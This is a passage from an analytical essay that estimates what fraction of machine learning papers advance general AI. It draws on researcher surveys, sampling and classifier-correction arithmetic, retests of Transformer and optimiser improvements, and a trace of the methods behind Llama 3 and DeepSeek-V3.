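Their study does show how well careful readers agree. Two people annotated 40% of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is how often the readers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When Kostikova and colleagues first rated abstracts from 0 to 5, their kappa was 0.27. It rose to 0.57 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions. Both teams asked easier questions than whether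 a paper brings AGI closer.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of study with software that detects values in abstracts, and proposes analyzing introductions and full papers next. Including introductions would matter for counting papers by their aims, since an author who hopes to contribute to AGI is more likely to say so there than in a 200-word abstract.

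Another approach is to count projects that openly pursue AGI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute made the first attempt in 2017 with *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which it introduced by saying that most AI research and development is on narrow AI. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the count in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 active projects in 37 countries. They call this a lower bound because they had found many projects that the first survey missed. They also warn that published aims can mislead, since most of the corporate projects didn't mention profit as a goal, though many presumably seek it.

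A list of projects can't be turned into a share of papers, because a project may publish anywhere from none to hundreds of papers a year. Papers by people outside all of the projects may also help the projects more than their own papers do.

### What researchers say about their own field

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, the best-known survey of this kind. It ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released, and the results cover 327 people who had each written at least two recent papers for ACL or its sister conferences. Of those who took a side, 67% agreed that a majority of published NLP research is of dubious scientific value, and 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI.

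Both majorities could be right if a few large projects were producing the advances while most papers added little, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and the student agreed on in 2013. But the answers don't give a share, because someone who thinks 51% of papers are dubious would agree with the first statement, and so would someone who thinks 95% are. Respondents also complained that "dubious" was unclear. It could mean that a paper's conclusions are wrong or merely that nobody needs them, and a sound paper on parsing might still do nothing for AGI.

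Michael and colleagues left AGI undefined and asked respondents to answer with whatever definition they thought the field should use. Among those who thought AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers, 74% saw recent models as steps toward it, compared with 37% of the rest. The survey doesn't show how much of that gap comes from different views of the models and how much from different ideas of AGI.

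The sample also covered only about 5% of the people who qualified, and it was lopsided. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL's members, and more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Such surveys still seem worth running, because they can correct people's impressions of what the field thinks. Michael and colleagues asked everyone to guess how the others would answer, and the average guess for "dubious" was 19 points too low. People in the field were more critical of its papers than they believed their colleagues to be, so an outsider who relies on a few conversations, as Sinick did, may get too kind an impression.

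Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers more directly about their aims in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 303 researchers in fields including machine learning, NLP, linguistics and neuroscience. Only 16.2% named developing intelligent systems as one of their research goals. Those who did were more likely to consider current systems intelligent. Across the whole sample, 29% held that view.

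This is the closest we have to a measurement of the student's claim that most researchers aren't trying to be relevant to AGI, and it supports him. But it doesn't measure the share of papers. An "intelligent system" need not be a general one, and 240 of the respondents worked or studied in academia, whereas many of the people who say they are building AGI work at companies.

### Which subfields count?

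Instead of reading papers, a reader could list the relevant subfields and add up the people in them. *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion about 2018, illustrates this approach. The person who started it wanted to know how much progress in ideas and tools could plausibly lead to AGI. They assumed this was nearly impossible to find out, so they asked how much money and how many researchers went into capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more capable rather than safer or better understood.

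The only numerical estimate of capabilities researchers was based on conference attendance and lab staff. About 8,500 people went to NeurIPS in 2018 and 4,000 to ICML, about 2,000 researchers worked at Google AI, and DeepMind had some 700 staff, of whom about 400 had PhDs. The answerer suggested 10,000 capabilities researchers and would have been surprised if a careful estimate fell outside the range of 1,000 to 100,000. Safety researchers were much easier to count because the field was small enough to list them by name. One participant had a spreadsheet of 37 researchers who focused on safety, not counting MIRI's, and 38 more who worked on it part-time.

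Better attendance figures would not have narrowed the range for capabilities by much, because the answerer wasn't sure whether to include people who mainly apply existing methods or people who advance a narrower subfield. Another participant expected that most of what is called capabilities research, such as using reinforcement learning on hospital data, does not bring AGI meaningfully closer. They also mentioned work that fits neither category, such as removing social bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

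The questioner then asked which subfields to include or leave out, and wanted ones with public data, admitting that the aim was to look where data was easiest to get. But subfields are too coarse a unit for this. Reinforcement learning covers both the hospital study and the post-training methods developers now use to improve language models' reasoning. Leaving it out would miss some of the most important papers of the past few years, while including it would also count papers like the hospital study.

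### Why topic is a poor substitute for contribution

Counts of papers on language models have the same problem, because many of these papers use an existing model. When Xia and colleagues sorted their papers by theme, those at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, were largely about prompting and ethics, and those at ASE, a software engineering conference, were about getting models to write, test and repair code. The papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR more often tried to improve the Transformer or run it with less compute. None of these studies calculated what fraction of all the papers only apply a model. It is probably well over half when a count includes every paper that mentions language models in its abstract.

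The count can also be too low, because much of what goes into a language model came from papers about something else. The most famous example is the Transformer, which was developed for machine translation. Translation researchers also popularised splitting rare words into frequent pieces, and the tokens of today's models descend from that practice. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that very deep networks remain trainable, came from image recognition and are now used in every layer of a Transformer. A count of papers on general-purpose AI in 2015 or 2016 would have missed the work on word pieces and residual connections.

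The two errors fit into one formula. Let *T* be the fraction of papers on the topic, *p* the fraction of those that contribute to AGI, and *q* the fraction of all other papers that do. Then the share is

*S* = *Tp* + (1 − *T*)*q*.

If *T* is 18.8%, as under Khanbayov and Kurban's broader rule, and we assume purely for illustration that *p* is 10% and *q* is 0.5%, the share is 1.88% + 0.41%, or about 2.3%. The topic count is then about eight times too high, even though it misses nearly a fifth of the relevant papers. Better keywords improve only *T*, which is already the best known of the three numbers, while estimating *p* and *q* requires reading papers.

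### Correcting a classifier

A language model could do this reading, given a written criterion. It will make mistakes, but anyone who knows how often it makes each kind can correct the total. Suppose that people have labelled a test set, and that on it the classifier flags 80% of the papers that truly count (its sensitivity) and rightly passes over 85% of those that don't (its specificity). It then flags 20% of a large collection. If the true share is *S*, the flags consist of 80% of the true papers and 15% of the others:

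0.20 = 0.80*S* + 0.15(1 − *S*)

*S* = (0.20 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) ≈ 7.7%.

In a collection of 10,000 papers, about 770 are actually about general-purpose AI, and the classifier finds about 615 of them. It also flags about 1,385 of the other 9,230, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong even though its specificity is 85%.

The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates. If the true specificity is 80%, false alarms alone would explain every flag and the share would be zero. If it is 90%, the share is 14.3%. Test sets are often small. In the check by Kostikova and colleagues, human readers labelled 445 papers, of which 383 mentioned language models and 62 did not. The classifier missed 21 of the 383, so its sensitivity for this easy question was about 95%, but its specificity could be measured only on the other 62. With 62 papers, a measured specificity of 85% has a margin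 of error of about 9 points either way, and the corrected share in the example could be anything from zero to about 19%.

All 445 papers had passed the keyword filter, so checking them could not show how many relevant papers the filter had excluded. Applying error rates measured on NLP papers to vision papers creates a similar problem.

A safer method is to have the classifier sort the papers into two piles and have people judge a random sample from each. In the example, they might read 500 of the 2,000 flagged papers and find about 154 that count (30.8%), then read 500 of the 8,000 unflagged papers and find about 10 (1.9%). Weighting each pile by its size gives 0.2 × 30.8% + 0.8 × 1.9%, which is again 7.7%, but this method doesn't require knowing the classifier's error rates beforehand. The readers will still disagree about some papers.

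### Looking for rare papers

The share could be far below 7.7% under a stricter criterion, such as adoption in a leading model. If it were 0.1%, even a classifier with 99% specificity and 80% sensitivity would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 papers, while correctly flagging eight of the ten that count.

Plain random sampling also works badly. If the true share is 0.1%, the chance that a sample of 1,000 papers contains no relevant ones is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A team that read 1,000 papers and found none would learn only that the share is probably below about 0.3%. They would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. To estimate the share to within about a fifth of its value, they would need around 100 relevant papers, and so a sample of about 100,000, which is more than these five conferences accepted in nine years.

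A better design divides the papers into groups, called strata, and samples most heavily where relevant papers are likely to be. Citation count is an obvious way to group them. Suppose 20 of 20,000 papers are relevant, with 16 among the 1,000 most cited and 4 among the other 19,000. A team that reads 500 papers from each group will find about 8 relevant ones in the first. Each stands for two papers, which gives the right total of 16. In the second group, the team will usually find none, but occasionally it will find one and estimate that the group contains 38.

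A stratified sample almost always includes at least one relevant paper, but the estimate is still imprecise. With a simple random sample of 1,000, the standard error of the estimated total is about 19.5 papers, nearly as large as the total itself, and stratifying reduces it to about 13. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the 19,000 papers that few people cite. The sample still has to include some of them, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether they contain 4 relevant papers or 40.

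Citations are also an imperfect guide. Michael and colleagues found that 82% of their respondents expected industry to produce the most cited work of the next decade, while 74% thought industry had too much influence. They take this as a sign that many researchers don't equate citations with value. A poor guide won't bias the estimate if the team samples every stratum and weights it properly, but it will waste some of their reading.

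Citations also take years to build up, so for last year's papers a team would have to use something else, such as reviewers' scores, the classifier's flags or prizes. NeurIPS (2025) lists seven papers that won its best-paper awards or were runners-up. They include work on attention in language models, on how well such models reason and on scaling laws, but also on the theory of online learning, in which a system makes predictions as the data arrive. A team could read every paper in a stratum this small in full.

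## How many published improvements hold up when others test them?

Anyone who judges papers by their abstracts has to trust the reported results. If an abstract reports that a new kind of layer improves language models, the reader will probably count the paper as a contribution. But other people can build on the layer only if it also works in their code, on their data and at the size of model they train. Researchers say such an improvement transfers. Several teams have measured how often published improvements transfer by rebuilding them and testing them side by side.

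### What makes a retest fair

The new method and the old one, called the baseline, should train on the same data with the same compute. It is harder to ensure that both are tuned equally well, because people must choose settings before each training run, such as the learning rate, which scales each update to the model. Researchers have usually tried many settings for the method they propose, but they may copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, checked a recipe that many papers had copied from GPT-3. By changing only the learning rate, they made a model of about 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Several papers that claimed to double the speed of training had used this recipe for their baseline.

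Chance also affects test results. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The runs' average scores on twelve benchmarks were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a standard deviation of about 0.21 points. With this much variation, a change with no real effect has about a 15% chance of beating a single baseline run by 0.3 points.

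A team that tests many methods will also see some succeed by chance. It can measure each method's gain relative to noise as *z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*, where *x* is the method's score, *m* the baseline's average and *s* the standard deviation. A useless method has about a 5% chance of scoring about two or more standard deviations above or below the baseline's average. If a team tests 19 useless methods, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 19 methods needs a result that luck would produce only 0.26% of the time, or a *z* of about 3.

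### Changes to the Transformer

In the best-known retest, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues put more than 40 published changes to the Transformer into one codebase. They trained a model of about 223 million parameters with each change, using the same data and, with few exceptions, the same settings. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful benefit.

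The number that helped depends on how large an improvement must be to count. Of the 51 variants in Narang and colleagues' results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, some by less than 0.01. Zhao and colleagues put the number of meaningful improvements at about five. The changes that clearly helped were mostly small, such as a different activation function (the function a network applies to each number inside a layer), or made the model larger or slower. Several other helpful changes came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test. This is a little worrying because it suggests that whether a method works can depend on details of the code it was developed in.

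Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models. They tested 19 changes, though they report 20 because they count the unmodified baseline. They chose the changes to cover the same parts of the Transformer as the 2021 study, so the set isn't a random sample. Each method also needed enough published detail to rebuild it and at least one published test in a model with half a billion parameters or more.

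Every 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the same roughly 23 billion tokens, in the same order. Before correction for testing 19 changes, six looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven were indistinguishable from it. After correction, five were worse and only Softpick and HybridNorm were better. The table shows those two, the other candidates that the team trained again at 3 billion parameters, and the worst failure. The corrected *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, multiplied by 19 and capped at 1. A difference counts as statistically significant if its corrected *p* is below 0.05.

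| Change | What it does | Gain at 1.2 billion (points) | Corrected *p* | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.9 | 0.00015 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Rescales numbers before attention but after the feed-forward layer | +0.7 | 0.027 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the numbers that attention compares | +0.5 | 0.23 | +1.4 |
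| Sandwich Norm | Rescales numbers before and after each part of a layer | +0.5 | 0.27 | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | Uses a simpler activation function | +0.5 | 0.35 | +0.9 |
| Selective Attention | Learns to play down distracting tokens | +0.4 | 0.61 | +1.1 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different activation function to QK-Norm | +0.3 | 1 | +1.7 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Sigmoid Attention | Weighs each token independently of the others | −16.1 | Below 0.0000001 | −18.0 |

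Training with HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters broke down with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Softpick was therefore the only change that passed the corrected test and also trained successfully at the larger size.

Two successes out of 19 is 10.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 33% by the usual exact method. If the true rate were below that range, two or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above, two or fewer would be that rare. Counting the baseline as a twentieth method barely changes the interval (1% to 32%). If only Softpick counts as a success, the rate is 5% and the interval runs from 0.1% to 26%. These intervals are calculated as if the 19 changes were a random sample of all such proposals, which they weren't.

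Even the two successes are less secure than their small *p* values suggest, because those values rely on a noise estimate from only three baseline runs. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick with three seeds and compared the two groups with a *t*-test, which allows for that uncertainty, and got *p* = 0.0053. That is good evidence about one method, but correcting for 19 comparisons raises *p* to 0.10, which would not pass.

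However, a strict test misses real gains. A change that truly adds half a point would reach a *z* of 3 only about a quarter of the time. The runs at 3 billion parameters suggest that the test did miss some gains. All seven candidates that finished beat the baseline by at least 0.9 points, although six of them had failed the corrected test at the smaller size. If the noise was no greater at 3 billion, the smallest of these gains is about three times the typical difference between two identical runs. The seven gains aren't independent, since three of the methods include QK-Norm and all seven were compared with a single baseline run, which may have scored low by chance. Still, more than two of the 19 changes probably help a little.

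A retest like this also leaves out the most successful papers, because once a change becomes standard, researchers include it in the baseline and no longer test it as a modification. The baseline that Zhao and colleagues used already contains the SwiGLU activation function and RMS normalisation, both of which did well in the 2021 test. The methods left to test are the ones that haven't yet been widely adopted.

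### Does each method need its own tuning?

Inventors of methods that fail often reply that the shared settings suited the baseline better. Narang and colleagues answered that a useful change shouldn't be so sensitive to settings, and that if settings were the main problem, the shared ones should have suited a few of the methods by chance. They also tried tuning one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of 25 configurations improved on their first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one method.

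Zhao and colleagues didn't tune each method separately, because they thought this would bring back the unequal effort they wanted to remove. HybridNorm might therefore train at 3 billion parameters with a lower learning rate. They also rebuilt only part of HyperConnections, because their code didn't support the rest, so the failure of their version is weak evidence about the original.

Wen and colleagues did tune every method, though they tested optimisers rather than network designs. They compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice, in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser one setting at a time, keeping the best value, until no change noticeably improved the loss. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and amount of text, then retuned only the sensitive settings for six more. At 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the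 best settings from the smaller runs.

To measure speed, they fitted AdamW's loss at each model size with the curve *L*(*D*) = α*D*^(−*B*) + β, where *D* is the number of training tokens and α, *B* and β are constants. If a new optimiser reached a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion by this curve, the speedup was 1.3. This is close to the compute-equivalent gain, but it counts tokens, so it ignores the extra arithmetic in each step, which good implementations can keep below 10%.

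Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times for most of these optimisers. Wen and colleagues measured speedups of at most 1.4 times, and only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, with the most training text, the model trained with Muon, one of the best new optimisers, averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for the model trained with AdamW. Their fitted curves predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, though that is a long extrapolation.

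The inventors' objection was partly right. An optimiser called Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters toward zero) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with 0.1, so forcing them to share a value would have been unfair. But careful tuning also helped AdamW, and the claimed advantages shrank. Seven of the ten newer optimisers were generally faster than AdamW in the smaller models, but none was twice as fast. Most of the published improvements therefore helped, but very few helped as much as the most ambitious papers claimed.

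The results of a retest can also fail to hold in other setups. Wen and colleagues found that an optimiser called Muon beat one called Mars, but in another comparison done at about the same time, Mars and a third method, AdEMAMix, both beat Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect the main reason for the difference is batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update. The other team did its most careful tuning with 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

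### Reasoning scores

The benchmarks for mathematical reasoning are much noisier. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models whose developers had used post-training to improve their reasoning. Many developers had reported scores on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Scores also vary between runs because language models choose their tokens partly at random. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three benchmarks, the standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 points and were largest on the smallest tests. Moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

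The retest ran every model on the same hardware and software, with settings suited to each, and averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks. Nine of the models came from adding reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Only one of these, DeepScaleR, improved robustly. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the original model. Another, Open-RS, showed no significant improvement, although its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%.

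The count of one in nine is a little strict. Two of the nine models were meant to give shorter answers rather than better ones. Another, FastCuRL, scored 36.3% on AIME 2024 and beat DeepScaleR on three of the four benchmarks other than AIME, but Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that its gains didn't carry over significantly to AIME 2025. But nobody retrained the models, so the repeated runs measure only the randomness of the test, and a lucky training run would still look like a better method.

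Reinforcement learning did better on models that had not yet had post-training. Three such methods raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on the MATH500 benchmark. Supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, also generally held up. Finetuning on the OpenThinker set of solutions raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. The solutions in these papers came from larger models, so the papers mostly show how to pass on an ability that another model already has. They count under the general-capability criterion, though they may do little to extend what the best models can do.

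### Do separate gains add up?

A method can pass a retest on its own and still be useless to a developer who already has another method that does the same job. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested for this by switching five changes on and off in a small language model. Sengupta ran a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two seeds. Each change was on in eight combinations and off in the other eight. The difference in average loss between the two groups estimates what the change contributes alongside the others, and every run contributes to all five estimates.

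Four changes lowered the loss. Mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token uses only a few of many small sub-networks, lowered it by an average of 0.098. Muon lowered it by 0.051. Replacing most attention layers with a running memory called Gated DeltaNet lowered it by 0.037, and extra normalisation lowered it by 0.019. The margin of error was about 0.004. The mixture-of-experts models used about as many parameters per token as the others but had roughly three times as many in total, so some of their advantage may come from size.

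The fifth change was a gate that adjusts the output of attention. When Sengupta added it to the plain model, the loss fell by 0.019. But across the 16 combinations, the gate raised the loss by 0.002 on average, which is within the margin of error. Someone who tested the gate only on the plain model could honestly report an improvement that developers with a better baseline wouldn't see. The 16 combinations can't fully separate the gate's effect from the joint effect of the other four changes, so this result illustrates that risk more than it shows whether gates help.

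Most of the gains combined. Of the 16 models, the one with all five changes had the lowest loss under both seeds, and turning on one change altered the benefit of another by at most about 0.024 in loss. But the models were tiny, with about 51 million active parameters and 300 million tokens of training text, and Sengupta measured only loss.

Zhao and colleagues tested nearly the same normalisation under the name Sandwich Norm, so some of the results can be checked against theirs. Sandwich Norm failed their corrected test, but it was ahead at both 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. With Sengupta's result, two unconnected teams have now found gains at three model sizes. Together, these gains are better evidence than any one of them alone, and they suggest that the corrected test missed a real improvement.

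### Gains that small experiments miss

The most serious objection to these retests is that they are too small. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, which mix the numbers representing each token with those of the three tokens before it. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, any benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen of these formed eight matched pairs, each with an ordinary Transformer and a version with Canon layers, and the Canon version had the higher average score in every pair. At 8 billion parameters, it matched the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 28% fewer tokens, a gain of 1/(1 − 0.28), or about 1.4.

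Judged by the earlier experiments alone, Canon layers would look like another idea that didn't transfer. The models in Zhao and colleagues' test saw less than a quarter as many tokens as those experiments used, so some of their seven indistinguishable changes may be useful too. But Allen-Zhu was testing his own method, and no independent team has repeated the result. He also switched to better training data, so he can't say whether the data or the larger number of tokens revealed the gain. A run at 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000, so he tried different learning rates instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. In every setting, the worst Canon model still beat the best ordinary one on the average score, which is hard to explain by luck.

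Gains can also shrink as models get larger. The optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters. HybridNorm gave a significant improvement at a smaller size, but a larger model that used it failed to train.

### Can a failed method be useful?

A method that doesn't transfer can still teach researchers something. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Sigmoid Attention finished training with a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, yet it scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks. SSMax, another attention change, had a loss 3.0% above the baseline's and scored 6 points lower. These results suggest that loss can be a poor guide to benchmark performance when researchers change how attention works. This matters for other retests that measured only loss, including Sengupta's.

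However, the warning came from the retest. The papers that introduced the methods had reported success, so without the retest, readers would have wrongly concluded that the methods worked. It seems fair to credit the original papers with some of what people learned from the methods' failure, but much less than their authors claimed.

### From a transfer rate to the share

Zhao and colleagues' figure of 2 in 19 is a rate among papers that propose a general improvement to the Transformer. Such tests exclude surveys, most theorems and papers on tumour scans, so the rates above don't measure the share of machine learning papers that bring AGI closer.

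If *g* is the fraction of all papers that propose a general improvement and *t* is the fraction of those that transfer, then these papers contribute *g* × *t* to the share. For illustration, if *g* were 10% and *t* were 10.5%, the contribution would be about 1% of all papers, or between 0.1% and 3.3% across the interval for *t*. A more lenient standard would count every variant that reached a lower loss, as 15 of 51 did in 2021, and would give about 3%.

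The true *t* for a typical paper is probably lower than the estimate from these tests. People spent money rebuilding only methods that had already attracted some attention, and Zhao and colleagues considered only methods that someone had already tried in a fairly large model. The tests also leave out the most successful methods, which have become part of the baseline. That lowers the estimate, but there are few such methods.

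The product also leaves out papers that contribute in other ways, such as by providing better data or a new ability. Some of the papers it includes may not matter, because a change can pass every retest with a gain of half a percentage point and still not be worth adding to a model.

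## How many papers went into a leading model?

Backward tracing means starting with a finished model and identifying the papers its developers used. It is the most direct way to apply the adoption criterion. It also covers the standard methods that researchers leave out when they retest published papers to see which ones work.

To trace a model, someone reads its technical report, in which the developers describe the model, and lists each design choice. They follow the citation for each choice to the paper that introduced it, and check that the developers used the method rather than only mentioning it. Reports often refer to an earlier model for details, so the tracer has to read that model's report too. Dividing the number of papers found this way by the number that researchers published over the same years gives an estimate of the share.

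### The methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best models that anyone could download when they came out in 2024, and their developers had explained the training in detail. Barnett also went through the reports on three predecessors, LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He listed methods that the developers had implemented, regardless of how often other researchers cited them, and added papers that the developers credited with inspiring a change. He wanted to find out how much compute it takes to develop new methods, which matters for proposals to limit compute.

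His catalogue contains 36 innovations in pretraining, dated from 2014 to 2024. He lists 24 as used in Llama 3 and 17 as used in DeepSeek-V3. Both models use five of them: the Transformer, byte-pair encoding, rotary position embedding (a way to encode each token's position in the text), the AdamW optimiser and ZeRO.

| Category | Innovations | From academia | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on many chips | 9 | 1 | ZeRO divides the optimiser's records among the chips instead of giving each chip a full copy |
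| Architecture | 8 | 1 | Grouped-query attention lets several parts of the attention step share stored data, which saves memory |
| Cheaper training steps | 7 | 2 | FlashAttention computes ordinary attention with less traffic to and from memory |
| Training process | 6 | 1 | Fill-in-the-middle teaches a model to supply missing text between two passages |
| Data and tokenisation | 4 | 2 | Byte-pair encoding builds tokens by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols |
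| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | Hoffmann and colleagues' rule divides compute between model size and text |

Few of these papers are obviously about intelligence. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 as more efficient ways to do mathematically equivalent operations. These methods leave the model's outputs essentially unchanged but let developers train it faster or on more chips. Most would have a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 when measured in FLOP, yet nobody could have trained these models without some such methods. The oldest entry is a 2014 paper on dividing work among groups of threads on a graphics chip. It comes from a conference on parallel programming and describes a compiler for simulating combustion, so a reader sorting that year's papers by topic would have had no reason to keep it.

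Companies produced 29 of the innovations and academic groups produced seven, although academia publishes far more papers. Academia accounted for 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry for 11.5%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. If those proportions held throughout the period, an industry paper was about 25 times as likely as an academic one to enter the catalogue, since (29 ÷ 11.5) ÷ (7 ÷ 68.1) ≈ 25.

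Part of that gap arises because developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. Barnett points out that DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3. At least four of Llama 3's 24 came from Meta. Removing these nine leaves 20 innovations from industry and seven from academia, and the ratio is still about 17. Academic papers may count for more than this suggests, because companies often build their methods on university work that the catalogue doesn't list. But industry clearly dominates the last step, turning an idea into something that works in a large model.

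The compute that experiments need may be one reason. The experiments for byte-pair encoding, a university project from 2015, took about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The experiments for a 2024 paper on predicting several tokens at once took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 43,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, though some of these still required access to many chips. For the rest, Barnett estimates that compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

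### Did the adopted methods help?

A trace shows which methods were used, but the developers may not know which ones helped. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, looked for evidence in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The study drew the reports at random, balanced by year, from 64 that met its conditions. All 64 cover models in a popular software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

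Twelve of the 40 reports claimed nothing new in architecture or training. The other 28 made 73 such claims. For 19 of the claims (26%), the report gave a controlled comparison of the model with and without the change, using the same model size, data and number of tokens. For another 20, the comparison changed other things at the same time, so a reader can't tell what caused any gain. The remaining 34 claims had no comparison. The report on the LongCat-Flash model made nine claims and gave no controlled comparison for any of them. Excluding that report raises the share of claims with a controlled comparison only to 30%.

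Two language models coded each report separately, and a third settled the disagreements. No person has checked their work. The first two models assigned the same level of evidence to 78% of the 51 claims that both had listed, with a kappa of 0.67. That is decent agreement, but two language models could make the same mistakes.

This doesn't justify cutting Barnett's 36 innovations to a quarter, because Türkoğlu counted what each report presented as its own invention, whereas most of Barnett's innovations came from earlier papers with their own experiments. Developers may also have run tests that they didn't report. DeepSeek-V3, which was in the sample, did better than most, with controlled tests for two of its three claims. Still, the study weakens the argument that adoption is a kind of replication. A developer who changes ten things at once and gets a better model has tested them only in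 combination, and one or two may have done nothing.

DeepSeekMoE, one of the 36, shows how this can happen inside a single entry. It is a mixture-of-experts design with many small sub-networks, or experts, plus a few shared ones that process every token. OLMoE, which describes another model, tested both ideas in controlled experiments and, as Türkoğlu recounts, concluded that having many small experts matters but that shared experts don't help. The catalogue counts DeepSeekMoE once whether one or both of its ideas help, which seems right for counting the papers that contributed but too generous for measuring how much each contributed.

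### How many papers did researchers publish over the same years?

Stanford HAI counts English-language publications on AI in computer science. The number rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. If it grew by the same percentage every year, the total for 2014 to 2024 was 1.93 million. If it grew by the same amount every year, the total was 2.06 million. Using 2 million, the share is

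36 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.0018%,

or about one paper in 56,000. Some of those publications aren't about machine learning. The software that sorted them by topic gave 76% of the 2024 publications the label "machine learning". If that fraction held throughout, the total falls to 1.5 million and the share rises to 0.0024%, which hardly matters next to the other uncertainties.

Including recent papers might make the share too small, because they have had less time to be useful, but the share is small without them too. Stopping the count at the end of 2022 leaves 22 innovations and about 1.5 million papers, for a share of 0.0015%. Papers by outsiders seem to take longer to reach a model, since seven of the eight innovations from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek.

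Most of the 2 million publications had little chance of affecting a language model. Many appeared in journals that few developers read, or applied a known method to a practical problem. The denominator is smaller if "machine learning papers" means only those at the leading conferences. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 61,014 papers from 2017 to 2024. About 11 of Barnett's innovations appeared there in those years: six at NeurIPS, three at ICLR and one each at ICML and ACL. The share is then 0.018%, ten times the first estimate.

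Barnett lists 34 innovations from 2017 or later, but two-thirds of them didn't appear at any of these conferences. Only the remaining third should be divided by 61,014; using all 34 would give an incorrect share of 0.056%. The paper on the SwiGLU activation function is a preprint that no conference published. ZeRO came out at a supercomputing conference, and rotary position embedding in a journal. An estimate based on the leading conferences alone will therefore miss most of what went into these two models.

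### Widening the count

Barnett catalogued only the papers that introduced pretraining methods. A fairer count of the papers a leading model needs would include more, but each addition requires an assumption.

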